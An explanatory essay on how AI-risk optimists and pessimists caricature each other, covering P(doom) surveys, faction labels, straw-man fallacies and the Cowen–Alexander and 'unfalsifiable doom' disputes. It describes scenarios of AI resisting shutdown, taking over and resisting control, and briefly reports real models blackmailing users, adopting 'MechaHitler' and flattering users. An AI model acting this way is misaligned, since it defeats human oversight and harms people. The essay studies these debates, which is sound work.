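# How AI-risk optimists and pessimists portray each other, and how to state an opponent's case fairly

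## The dispute over AI extinction risk and the names for its sides

Researchers, technology executives and writers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. The outcome in dispute is called an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as people losing control of their future to machines. Many of them state their view as a probability, known informally as P(doom). The argument is older than today's AI systems, but it reached a mass audience only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In September 2026 it became a public quarrel, and the press published guides to who was on which side.

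AI-risk pessimists give such a catastrophe a substantial probability. In outline, they argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than write them line by line, so nobody can specify or check exactly what a system ends up pursuing. If a system much more capable than people pursued something they didn't want, it would have a reason to stop them from interfering and the means to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued this for two decades. Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says time is running out in a report by the American network NPR, republished by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio hold milder versions of the view, as does Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable systems.

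AI-risk optimists think the catastrophe is very unlikely. Some, including the vocal venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expect very powerful AI and think it will do enormous good. Others, the sceptics, doubt that AI will become capable enough to threaten anyone's survival in the foreseeable future. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and Bengio, has called their warnings overblown for years. He shares some views with each group, since he doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence but also thinks engineers could control a smarter machine.

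### How far apart the estimates are

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the risk. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%, Yudkowsky above 95%, Bengio at 20%, Hinton at 10–20%, and LeCun below 0.01%. The highest figure is about ten thousand times the lowest. The list is second-hand (its sources include Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI), and people revise their numbers, so the decimals can't be trusted.

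The figures also don't all measure the same event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's 10–25% as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Bengio's 20% is the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Neither is strictly a probability of extinction. Amodei's number, for example, would presumably include a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity.

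Famous people are a bad sample, since holding an extreme view on this question is one way to become famous. The best evidence on ordinary researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues. In the 2024 round, 1,580 researchers answered, and AI Impacts titled its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

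The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who got that version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. It's not obvious which camp someone who answers 5% belongs to.

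People who are frightened of AI may be more likely to fill in surveys like this. Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and self-selection can affect the results a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for example, reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began.

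Grace gives a good reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had the same 5% median as everyone else, so activists can't be producing that figure. But that also means the 5% doesn't depend on anyone having thought hard about the question.

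Another reason to treat the numbers cautiously is that respondents gave very different answers to two nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, respondents collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. They gave even odds that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116, 69 years later. Grace calls the survey's forecasts rough estimates and thinks their main use is to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. They do refute it, since between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

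### Why "optimist" and "pessimist" are poor labels

The words "optimist" and "pessimist" don't distinguish between how capable AI will become and how dangerous it would be at that level. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, P(doom) is roughly the probability that AI becomes highly capable multiplied by the probability of doom if it does. Someone who thinks highly capable AI is unlikely but would be very dangerous can therefore arrive at the same number as someone who thinks it is likely but would probably be safe.

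Suppose a doubter gives a 2% chance that AI far surpasses humans this century, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. An enthusiast is 95% sure that AI will far surpass humans, but gives a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does, so the overall chance is 0.95%. Both count as AI-risk optimists. But the doubter thinks that powerful AI would be terrifying and probably isn't coming, while the enthusiast expects it to remake the world, so they ought to react quite differently to the same news. If an AI system proves a famous theorem, the doubter has reason to reconsider, while the enthusiast already expected such a result.

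Andreessen is much closer to the enthusiast. He is an accelerationist, a group that Prospect magazine describes as believing that AI will save lives, so people owe it to future generations to speed up the research. Someone who thinks chatbots are glorified autocomplete also has a low P(doom), but shares almost none of his other views.

"Optimist" in its everyday sense is also a confusing label, because many people are both hopeful and afraid. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI able to outperform humans at everything were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

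The slang term "doomer" is worse, and it is mostly a name that other people apply. In September 2025, an NPR report republished by New Hampshire Public Radio put "AI Doomers" in quotation marks. A year later, the news agency AFP used the word without them in a guide to the factions, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). AFP's doomers include both Yudkowsky, who puts the risk above 95%, and Amodei, whose range starts at 10% and whose company builds the technology he warns about. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that being called a doomer makes him very angry. The label suggests someone who is sure of disaster, but by Amodei's own estimate things will probably turn out all right.

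"Booster" is the matching name for people who want AI to go faster, and it too comes largely from outside the group. Andreessen's own word is "techno-optimist", which he used in the title of his manifesto. "Sceptic" is politer, and people will accept it, but it doesn't specify what the person doubts. It works best for someone who doubts that AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous. Researchers studying the disagreement have also used it for any participant with a low estimate of the risk, whatever the reason.

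### The people worried about present harms

Another group doesn't fit well on a scale from optimist to pessimist. Its members work on harms that AI systems already cause or worsen, such as discrimination, the mistreatment of workers and the concentration of power. Many of them consider talk of extinction a distraction. Many would count as AI-risk optimists if P(doom) were the only measure, even though they have spent their careers documenting the damage AI does.

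Their disagreement with the extinction-risk group became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to limit AI's harm to society. They objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over the harm the industry was already doing. By September of that year, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) treated the two groups as established factions in the debate, alongside a third with commercial or national-security motives.

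*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) tries to persuade two groups, which it labels Ethics and Alignment, to stop thinking in binary terms. It begins with the stereotypes. In the stereotype, Ethics people care about bias and inequality, see the problems as social, and think the excitement about AI is unjustified. Alignment people care about extinction, see a technical problem, and think the excitement is justified. Ethics people complain that talk of extinction draws money and political attention away from present harms, and that Alignment people dismiss their expertise. Alignment people complain that they ask for arguments and get insults ("fearmongering", or a comparison to religion), and that phrases like "spicy autocorrect" are used to dismiss the possibility that language models will become the basis of autonomous agents.

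The main argument against this binary is that it bundles together separate questions: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether recent progress is a real step change, whether an uncontrollable system could cause extinction, and whether AI companies gain from talk of existential risk. People's answers correlate, but many hold combinations that match neither stereotype, and people on the political left and right are on both sides of the extinction question. The usual vocabulary makes matters worse. Calling bias a "near-term" problem implies that those who work on it are short-sighted and that the problem will soon go away. Reserving "safety" for preventing extinction implies that discrimination doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects.

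The paper concedes that the two sides really disagree about one central question. Alignment people generally think that continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable agents possible, while Ethics people think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or nil. Many of their other differences follow from this one, including how urgent the matter is and what regulation would be proportionate. So calling the division "false" is a little strong. The mistake is to treat one large disagreement as if it settled everything else a person believes. There is also little evidence of how common the stereotypes are. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas say in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural*, a later version of the paper, that they drew heavily on press articles, personal blogs and social media posts, which provide plenty of examples of insults but are a poor guide to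 how many people believe them.

Bristow and colleagues are more persuasive on why the stereotypes do damage. They borrow the idea of sorting from political science. Sorting happens when people come to hold one of two exclusive sets of opinions, even though the opinions could vary independently. It makes it easier for each side to caricature the other and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who openly agree with the other side about something. They recommend becoming a surprising validator and testing disputed claims empirically where possible, and they think the lesson also applies to the dispute between accelerationists and the cautious.

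### The quarrel of September 2026

That quarrel reached its largest audience so far after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he explained his reasons in a thread on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quoted in its headline his accusation that the companies were "gambling with our lives".

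Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly backed Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. On 9 September, as questions about P(doom) rose, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explained the fears to Axios readers. The next day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him calling that figure "ridiculously high".

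News reports shouldn't have grouped these numbers together, because they have different time limits and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of them with their conditions. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no time limit in the statement quoted. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone could accept Williams's figure and still have a fairly low P(doom) overall if they were confident that governments would act.

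Euronews and AFP both published guides to the factions on 15 September. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense. AFP's fuller guide lists Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Yudkowsky as doomers. Their opponents, the accelerationists, include Andreessen, Huang and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. They oppose regulation and call the doomers a well-financed "cult" and a front for companies that want to crush their rivals. AFP places Google, Microsoft, Amazon and, more ambiguously, OpenAI in a cautious middle group of large companies.

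AFP's guide is useful for seeing who has money and influence, but as a description of opinion it shares the faults of the labels it uses. AFP sorts people by their conclusions rather than their reasoning, so LeCun appears beside Huang in the go-faster camp. It omits the researchers who work on present harms, one of the three factions of 2023, and the middle ground it describes consists entirely of corporations. AFP reports that critics call Amodei a hypocrite and that accelerationists make their fortunes from AI's success, but includes hardly a sentence on why anyone in either camp thinks that AI would, or wouldn't, escape human control.

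## What makes a portrayal a caricature

Calling Amodei a doomer is inaccurate, but the two sides complain much less about crude labels than about having their arguments misrepresented. A caricature exaggerates an opponent's views or character, or substitutes different ones. Philosophers who study argument have analyzed the distortion of views fairly carefully, mostly in work on the straw man fallacy.

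### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Aristotle expected a serious debater to represent other people's views faithfully, but the straw man fallacy got its name much later. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, found no textbook that listed it before 1956. Under the definition he adopts, one arguer attributes a position to another, the other person's real position is different, and the first arguer criticises the attributed position as though it were the real one. Misquoting someone in passing is sloppy, but it is a straw man only when the speaker uses the misquotation to refute them.

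A common way to build a straw man is to drop the qualifications. In Walton's example, Arlene tells Bob, a moderate environmentalist, that he is committed to eliminating all private property and industrial manufacturing. In the AI dispute, the same move turns "there is a 10% chance of catastrophe" into "we are all going to die".

A critic can also describe an argument accurately and still mislead people by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added this as a second form of the straw man fallacy, called the weak man. Ribeiro (2008) explains in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* that the familiar form misrepresents how strong a particular argument is, while the weak man misrepresents how strong the opposition is overall.

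Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, split the weak man fallacy into steps. The critic selects the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, and then draws or implies a conclusion about the whole case or the person making it. In their example, Serenity gives several independent reasons for buying local food. Archer replies that the fuel savings are tiny, which may be entirely right, but then declares the whole movement crazy. According to anotherpanacea's *The Weak Man Fallacy*, Talisse considers weak men harder to detect than straw men. That seems right, since anyone who checks the quotation will find it's genuine.

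In a hollow man, as Aikin and Casey describe it, the critic makes up a silly position, attributes it to a real but vaguely defined group, and refutes it. A phrase like "some say" is the usual sign. Aikin and Casey cite the columnist Peggy Noonan, who in 2012 claimed that "some left-wing men" were happy to let women kill children up to the age of 15.

Walton also discusses a trick that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed in 1847. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another from other members, then attributes the conclusion to all of them, though possibly none of them accepts it. AI-risk optimists are an easy target for this because they include both enthusiasts and sceptics about AI's abilities. A critic who wrote that optimists believe in "a toy that will cure cancer" would be combining two real opinions into one that nobody holds.

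### Stereotypes and attributed motives

Straw, weak and hollow men misstate an argument or the state of the debate, while stereotypes and attributed motives describe the people who make the argument. *Rationality is not reversed irrationality*, an essay on LessWrong (a forum where many AI-risk pessimists write), treats the economist Tyler Cowen's attitude to AI risk as a perhaps unconscious decision to run from anxiety. Cowen's published arguments could neither confirm nor refute that. Cowen does something similar in his essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), which dismisses just about every response to AI he had seen, from optimists and pessimists alike, as "copes".

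The two kinds of portrayal can overlap. In another of Walton's examples, George is fed up with postal strikes and wants private companies to deliver the mail. Bob answers, "But George, you are a communist." If George is an avowed communist, that is a reasonable point about consistency. If he is only mildly left-wing, Bob has misstated George's position, which makes his reply a straw man as well as a personal attack. "But you run an AI company" is a similar reply to Amodei. He does run one, and people can fairly ask how that fits with his warnings, but the reply does not address his reasons for worrying.

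The distinction between caricaturing an argument and caricaturing a group matters mainly because the two need different evidence. You can check whether a critic has misstated an argument by comparing the critic's version with the original. Finding out whether a group is ignorant, paid or cultish takes more than a handful of embarrassing quotations. You need to know something about its members, such as where their money comes from and whether they ever change their minds.

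### Three tests

The definitions suggest three questions to ask about any portrayal of an opposing view:

1. Does an identifiable person hold it? If the critic can't point to anyone, it may be a hollow man.
2. Is it typical of the side's careful advocates? If it isn't, and the critic treats it as though it were, it's a weak man.
3. Would the people who hold it accept the wording? If they wouldn't, it may be a straw man.

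Finding an identifiable person who holds the view has become too easy to be a good test. Somebody online believes almost anything, so a critic who has made up a silly opinion can usually find a commenter who shares it. Picking out such commenters is known as nut-picking. The question about careful advocates therefore matters most. It is also the hardest to answer, because a side in a public debate has no official text, and people have to rely on their background knowledge of what its members think. Walton quotes two logicians, Vernon and Nissen, who argue that any doctrine with a large following over many years must have some merit, so people who attack only a ridiculous version of it are underestimating their opponents. Astrology seems to be a counterexample to the premise, but avoiding attacks on only the ridiculous version is still good advice.

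Someone's agreement or objection to a portrayal of their view doesn't prove whether it is accurate, so the portrayal still has to be checked against the text. Walton gives people who are present special authority over what they now think, but holds them to what they said earlier. Someone who wrote that AI will certainly kill everyone can't complain when a critic repeats "certainly". If the person is absent, Walton gives them the benefit of the doubt wherever their words allow more than one reading. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) discusses a possibility that some theorists had ruled out, which is that the victim of a straw man can come to accept the distorted version as what they meant.

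A straw man works only on people who don't know that it misrepresents the opponent. Aikin and Casey (2017) say in *Straw man* that the only way to detect the misrepresentation is to know the correct version. People who have read only one side of the AI dispute are therefore badly placed to judge how fairly that side describes the other.

### Paperclips, hatred and "nothing can go wrong"

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were capable enough, it would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, and it would stop anyone from switching it off, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. The thought experiment is meant to show that a machine can be lethal without malice, even if its goal sounds harmless.

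Pessimists themselves use the thought experiment of an AI that turns us into paperclips, so whether an attack on it is fair depends on what the critic takes it to be. It is a typical illustration of their worry, but few careful pessimists would accept it as a description of what they expect. The objection that no company would give a powerful machine such a stupid goal is a decent argument against the scenario as a forecast. It doesn't address the main worry, which is that developers can't specify or check what goals their systems end up with. A critic who offers this objection as a refutation of AI risk in general is attacking a weak man, a real but weak version of the opposing case.

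Mentioning paperclips doesn't by itself make a portrayal a caricature. *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (New Savanna, 2023) quotes a December 2022 talk in which Cowen said the worry was that AI "may pulp us into paperclips or destroy us", then turned to how that worry had become entangled with fighting malaria. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes an interview in which he said he had never been convinced that AI would destroy the world "or turn us into paper clips". The phrasing is a bit mocking, but he doesn't claim in either remark to refute anyone by refuting the paperclip story.

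Critics can even attack an argument they know is bad, if they say that it is bad. Aikin and Casey imagine two people discussing the case against gay marriage. One of them mentions a blogger who argued that gay marriage would lead to his marrying his box turtle, and calls this a particularly bad argument. The speaker rejects a poor argument without pretending that the other side has nothing better.

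"AI will hate us" is a better candidate for a hollow man. In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) contrasts AI with the killer robots of films, which "spring to life and decide to murder the human race". He doesn't attribute this idea to anyone. Yudkowsky, the most obvious target, wrote in 2008 that an AI could have another use for people's atoms without hating or loving them. He would reject the robots coming to life and any suggestion of hatred, but "murder the human race" is fairly close to his prediction. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI would probably kill everyone, and would do so on purpose if people were in its way. Andreessen also gives a separate section to whether AI will kill everyone, so it would be unfair to treat this one line as his whole case.

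It's hard to find anyone who thinks that nothing can go wrong with AI, though pessimists in turn describe optimists this way. Huang calls talk of extinction nonsense, but that doesn't rule out lesser harms. LeCun's estimate is tiny but not zero. In the comments under Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a self-described optimist about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) gives a P(doom) of 0.1–10%. The top of that range matches the bottom of Hinton's. One anonymous commenter proves little about optimists in general, but the answers of net optimists in the AI Impacts survey also suggest that optimists see some risk.

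### Cowen and Alexander in March 2023

A well-documented case began on 27 March 2023, when Cowen, a George Mason University professor, published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

Cowen writes that almost all living Americans have known only American dominance and an absence of truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end at least the second. Nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either, including Yudkowsky and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also thinks that long discussion makes people gloomier than they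 should be, because destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together.

Cowen then raises an obvious objection, asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the stable period is ending anyway and the question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He argues that AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and extend American leadership. Waiting might mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", but he also supports constructive work on alignment and has funded some of it.

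Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 33%, answered Cowen within days in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduced Cowen's argument to two steps, that the situation is completely uncertain and that therefore it'll be fine, and called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. He inserted his own sentence, "Therefore, it'll be fine," between two quotations from Cowen, one on the printing press and one on people who argue themselves into worrying.

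Alexander said he would normally try to steelman an opponent (build the strongest version of the case), but was having trouble finding one here. He offered three attempts:

- Things that wipe out humanity are very rare, so the base rate is low. Alexander replies that other base rates are available. About a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent species has arisen in the human line, and each time it wiped out its predecessor.
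- There might be 100 possible outcomes, with extinction only one of them, so its chance is 1%. Alexander imagines an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Anyone could list dozens of peaceful explanations for it, but a longer list wouldn't make the ship any safer, because the items on it aren't equally likely or equally specific.
- A danger that nobody has proved counts as zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, and so told everyone to relax.

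He also wanted a number. Cowen had called existential risk a "distant possibility", and Alexander asked whether that meant 33%, 5–10% or 1%.

In that week's *Thursday assorted links* on Marginal Revolution, Cowen declared himself a big fan of Alexander's and called the post "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He listed points that Alexander had supposedly ignored. Some of these complaints hold up better than others:

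| Point Cowen said Alexander had missed | Cowen's essay | Alexander's post |
|---|---|---|
| AI is happening anyway | Argued at length | Quotes "We already have taken the plunge"; replies with a joke about regulators |
| Historical reasoning | Central | Quotes it and offers rival comparisons |
| Hayek and Knightian uncertainty (the kind nobody can put a probability on) | Mentions Hayek in passing and "radical uncertainty", but not Knight | Quotes the mention of Hayek without discussing it |
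| China | Argued | Absent |
| Safety can't improve until there is more progress | Absent | Absent |
| Long discussions drift towards pessimism | Argued | Quotes it without replying |

Cowen is right on the most important point, that Alexander misrepresents his conclusion. In the essay, "So we should take the plunge" comes after several paragraphs on the end of stability, the benefits and China. Alexander leaves those paragraphs out and goes straight from the passage on uncertainty to that sentence, which makes Cowen seem to want to go ahead because nobody knows anything. Cowen also doesn't write that it'll be fine. He expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, but he still expects a lot of bad, and he partly blames the printing press for the Wars of Religion.

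So Alexander's restatement is a straw man. Cowen is an identifiable person and one of the more careful people on his side, but he rejected the wording at once, and his text mostly supports his objection. The restatement is also partly a weak man, because Alexander, like Archer with the local food, attacked one of several reasons and wrote as if the others didn't exist.

"Gross" seems too strong, though, because Cowen does move from ignorance to calm in one part of the essay. He writes that all the possibilities are distant, so the fact that catastrophe is one of them "simply should not impress you very much". The starship is a good reply to that. Several people who commented on Mowshowitz's response had trouble with the same reasoning, and one was deeply confused about why uncertainty should count against risk. It also isn't fair to blame Alexander for missing the point about safety needing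 more progress, since Cowen hadn't made it. Aikin and Casey warn that if someone improves an argument after the event, the original critic can look as though he attacked a straw man when he didn't.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another pessimist, handled the same essay better. He disagreed just as firmly, but he described Cowen's view in Cowen's own phrase, "radical agnosticism", and replied to the essay passage by passage. He thinks agnosticism makes sense for almost all technologies, but not for AI above a certain level of capability. In his view, most outcomes are bad once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, so the danger doesn't depend on any one detailed story. Cowen would have to answer this argument, unlike "it'll be fine".

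The philosopher Richard Chappell avoids Alexander's mistake in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (January 2026). When other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he wonders whether they think the danger is negligible, or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable, but doesn't assume which one they hold. Alexander's demand for a number was a step in that direction, but unfortunately his made-up conclusion obscured it.

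In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Alexander told readers that the dispute was partly about whether he had misunderstood Cowen, and he linked to the original, which made it easy for them to check.

Cowen and Alexander fell out again in May 2025, this time over foreign aid. In Marginal Revolution's *Scott Alexander replies* (2025), Cowen complained that Alexander "makes up words for me and puts them in quotation marks". The invented words included a question about eating a burrito prepared by an Ethiopian camel farmer. Parody like this is hard to classify. The words are obviously a joke, but Cowen took them to imply that he had criticised Alexander for not reading enough books, which he says he never did. A year later, after what he called a minor spat with someone who had misinterpreted his own beliefs about AI, Alexander listed them all in *My AI Opinions* (2026).

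### Harsh criticism and unwelcome facts

A portrayal can be fair without being polite. Walton considers it inherently reasonable to argue by drawing negative implications from an opponent's position, provided the opponent really holds it. Alexander's starship example makes Cowen's reasoning look silly, but it is fair because that reasoning is in what Cowen wrote.

Aikin and Casey accept some distortion. A music teacher who tells a student that their playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a point about intonation. On their account, a straw man is fallacious because the speaker uses it to end the argument early and make the opponent look unworthy of a hearing. Cowen's essay has a good joke about a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" from LessWrong, which is harmless on its own. But he later tells readers not to listen to people who argue from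 old LessWrong posts, advising them not to be "suckered into taking their bait."

An unflattering claim isn't a caricature if it's true. In his reply to Alexander, Cowen complained that the signatories of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause came from too few fields, and asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were. Anyone can check that against the list of signatories. Cowen also called the signatories arrogant, but that is a claim about their character, and a list of names is weak evidence for it.

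In the same post, Cowen refers to a "call for violence" by Yudkowsky, who had just argued in Time magazine that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce an international ban on training powerful AI. Many people find that proposal appalling, and it's fair to report that he made it. The phrase is accurate in a sense, since airstrikes are violent, but it could also suggest that he wanted individuals to attack AI researchers, which he hadn't proposed. Cowen mentions the airstrikes a few sentences later, so his readers probably understood, but someone who repeated only the phrase would mislead people.

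## How optimists portray pessimists

AI-risk optimists accuse pessimists of many things, but four accusations recur. They say that pessimists make claims nobody could ever disprove, belong to something like a cult, serve the AI companies whether or not they mean to, and are gloomy people who would expect the worst of any technology. The first is the most serious because it concerns the argument itself, and anyone can check it against what pessimists have written. The other three mostly concern the people making the argument and have weaker evidence.

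### "Unfalsifiable"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the leading case for AI catastrophe is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show it to be wrong. They founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, and they are replying to critics who tell them that their work will destroy the world.

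They begin with a complaint. They would like to answer these critics properly, but people who work on AI safety share neither a standard argument nor a single text that sets it out. So they take Yudkowsky as the central figure, and his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the nearest thing to a canonical statement. Their argument against it goes roughly like this:

1. The book's thesis is about today's training methods. If developers keep using them, AIs will end up with preferences very unlike ours, and once they are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.
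2. A theory about today's methods ought to predict something about today's models. If it only makes predictions about future superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".
3. The evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer doesn't support them. Their online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users. These are human failings rather than alien ones, and they are rare.
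4. Everyday experience points the other way. Millions of people use AI in situations that never appeared in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.
5. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this experience, because developers train chatbots to sound friendly. But anyone could discount any good behaviour that way. A colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, and without specific evidence nobody should think so.
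6. They have done this before. They didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable ones behave well, and they have always maintained that their theory was compatible with the news.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science.

They also attack the theory directly. Nobody watching evolution could have predicted that people would come to love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be just as hard to predict what trained AIs end up wanting. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, can change all of those numbers. They think training a network is more like raising a child, and a child raised where everyone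 considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree.

They also reject the book's claim that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. They expect a long period between powerless and all-powerful AI, in which AIs can resist control only some of the time. Microsoft already has an intermediate level of power like this, since nobody can simply switch it off but it couldn't take over the world. During that period, engineers would have time to notice and fix problems.

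S.K. gives the fullest reply in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line commentary posted on LessWrong. In S.K.'s short summary of the book's main argument, developers can't tell why a model does one thing and not another, and training instils goals that at best correlate with whatever the training rewarded, not with what the developers were trying to instil. Those goals are hard to predict and unlikely to include human flourishing, so the AI comes into conflict with people and wins. This is a usable list of premises, which weakens the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares never lay theirs out cleanly.

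S.K. also answers the everyday evidence by arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. This seems right, but it is the sort of reply that Barnett and colleagues object to, because it explains why the theory predicts the missing evidence. S.K. has a stronger argument about the human failings, which is that the Nazis were human, so it isn't very comforting to learn that an AI's drives resemble ours.

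More replies came in early 2026, when a reader posted a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety.) A commenter called nonn thought the point about gradient descent was mistaken. nonn argued that being able to change every number in a network doesn't amount to fine control, because developers make those changes using a fairly simple measure of error and updating rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA. nonn also thought that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, since the worrying behaviour might not appear until models are very capable.

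These replies mostly miss a tension in the essay. Barnett and colleagues think the theory is effectively untestable, but they also think the good behaviour of today's chatbots counts against it. If that behaviour is evidence against the theory, then the theory is testable. They could answer that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing the theory to fit the results. That would be a serious charge, but proving it would require dated quotations of what the two men predicted, and the essay includes none.

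Taken literally, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is very easy to falsify, because it is false if someone builds it and people live. But if the theory is right, that test comes too late to help anyone, so critics want predictions about the years before. That's often reasonable. An engineer who expects a bridge to collapse can usually say where the cracks will appear. An actuary, on the other hand, can be certain that a man of sixty will be dead in seventy years while having very little idea whether he will die next year. But the actuary has records of millions of deaths, and nobody has records of superintelligences. Someone who is more than 95% sure of the ending should explain how a theory can be so precise about the outcome while being so vague about the years leading up to it.

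Optimists who expect superintelligence have a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues predict that engineers will catch and fix problems during the middle stretch. They write that OpenAI made its models much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them and patching what went wrong. But none of those models could seriously resist being patched, so this isn't much of a test of the prediction either.

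By the three tests, the essay does well as a review of one book. Yudkowsky and Soares are identifiable people, and Barnett and colleagues quote them at length. Barnett and colleagues also summarize the thesis well, writing that people would die as a side effect of the AI pursuing something else, a point plenty of critics get wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably object to "unfalsifiable", but they don't have to agree with the word because it criticizes their view rather than restating it.

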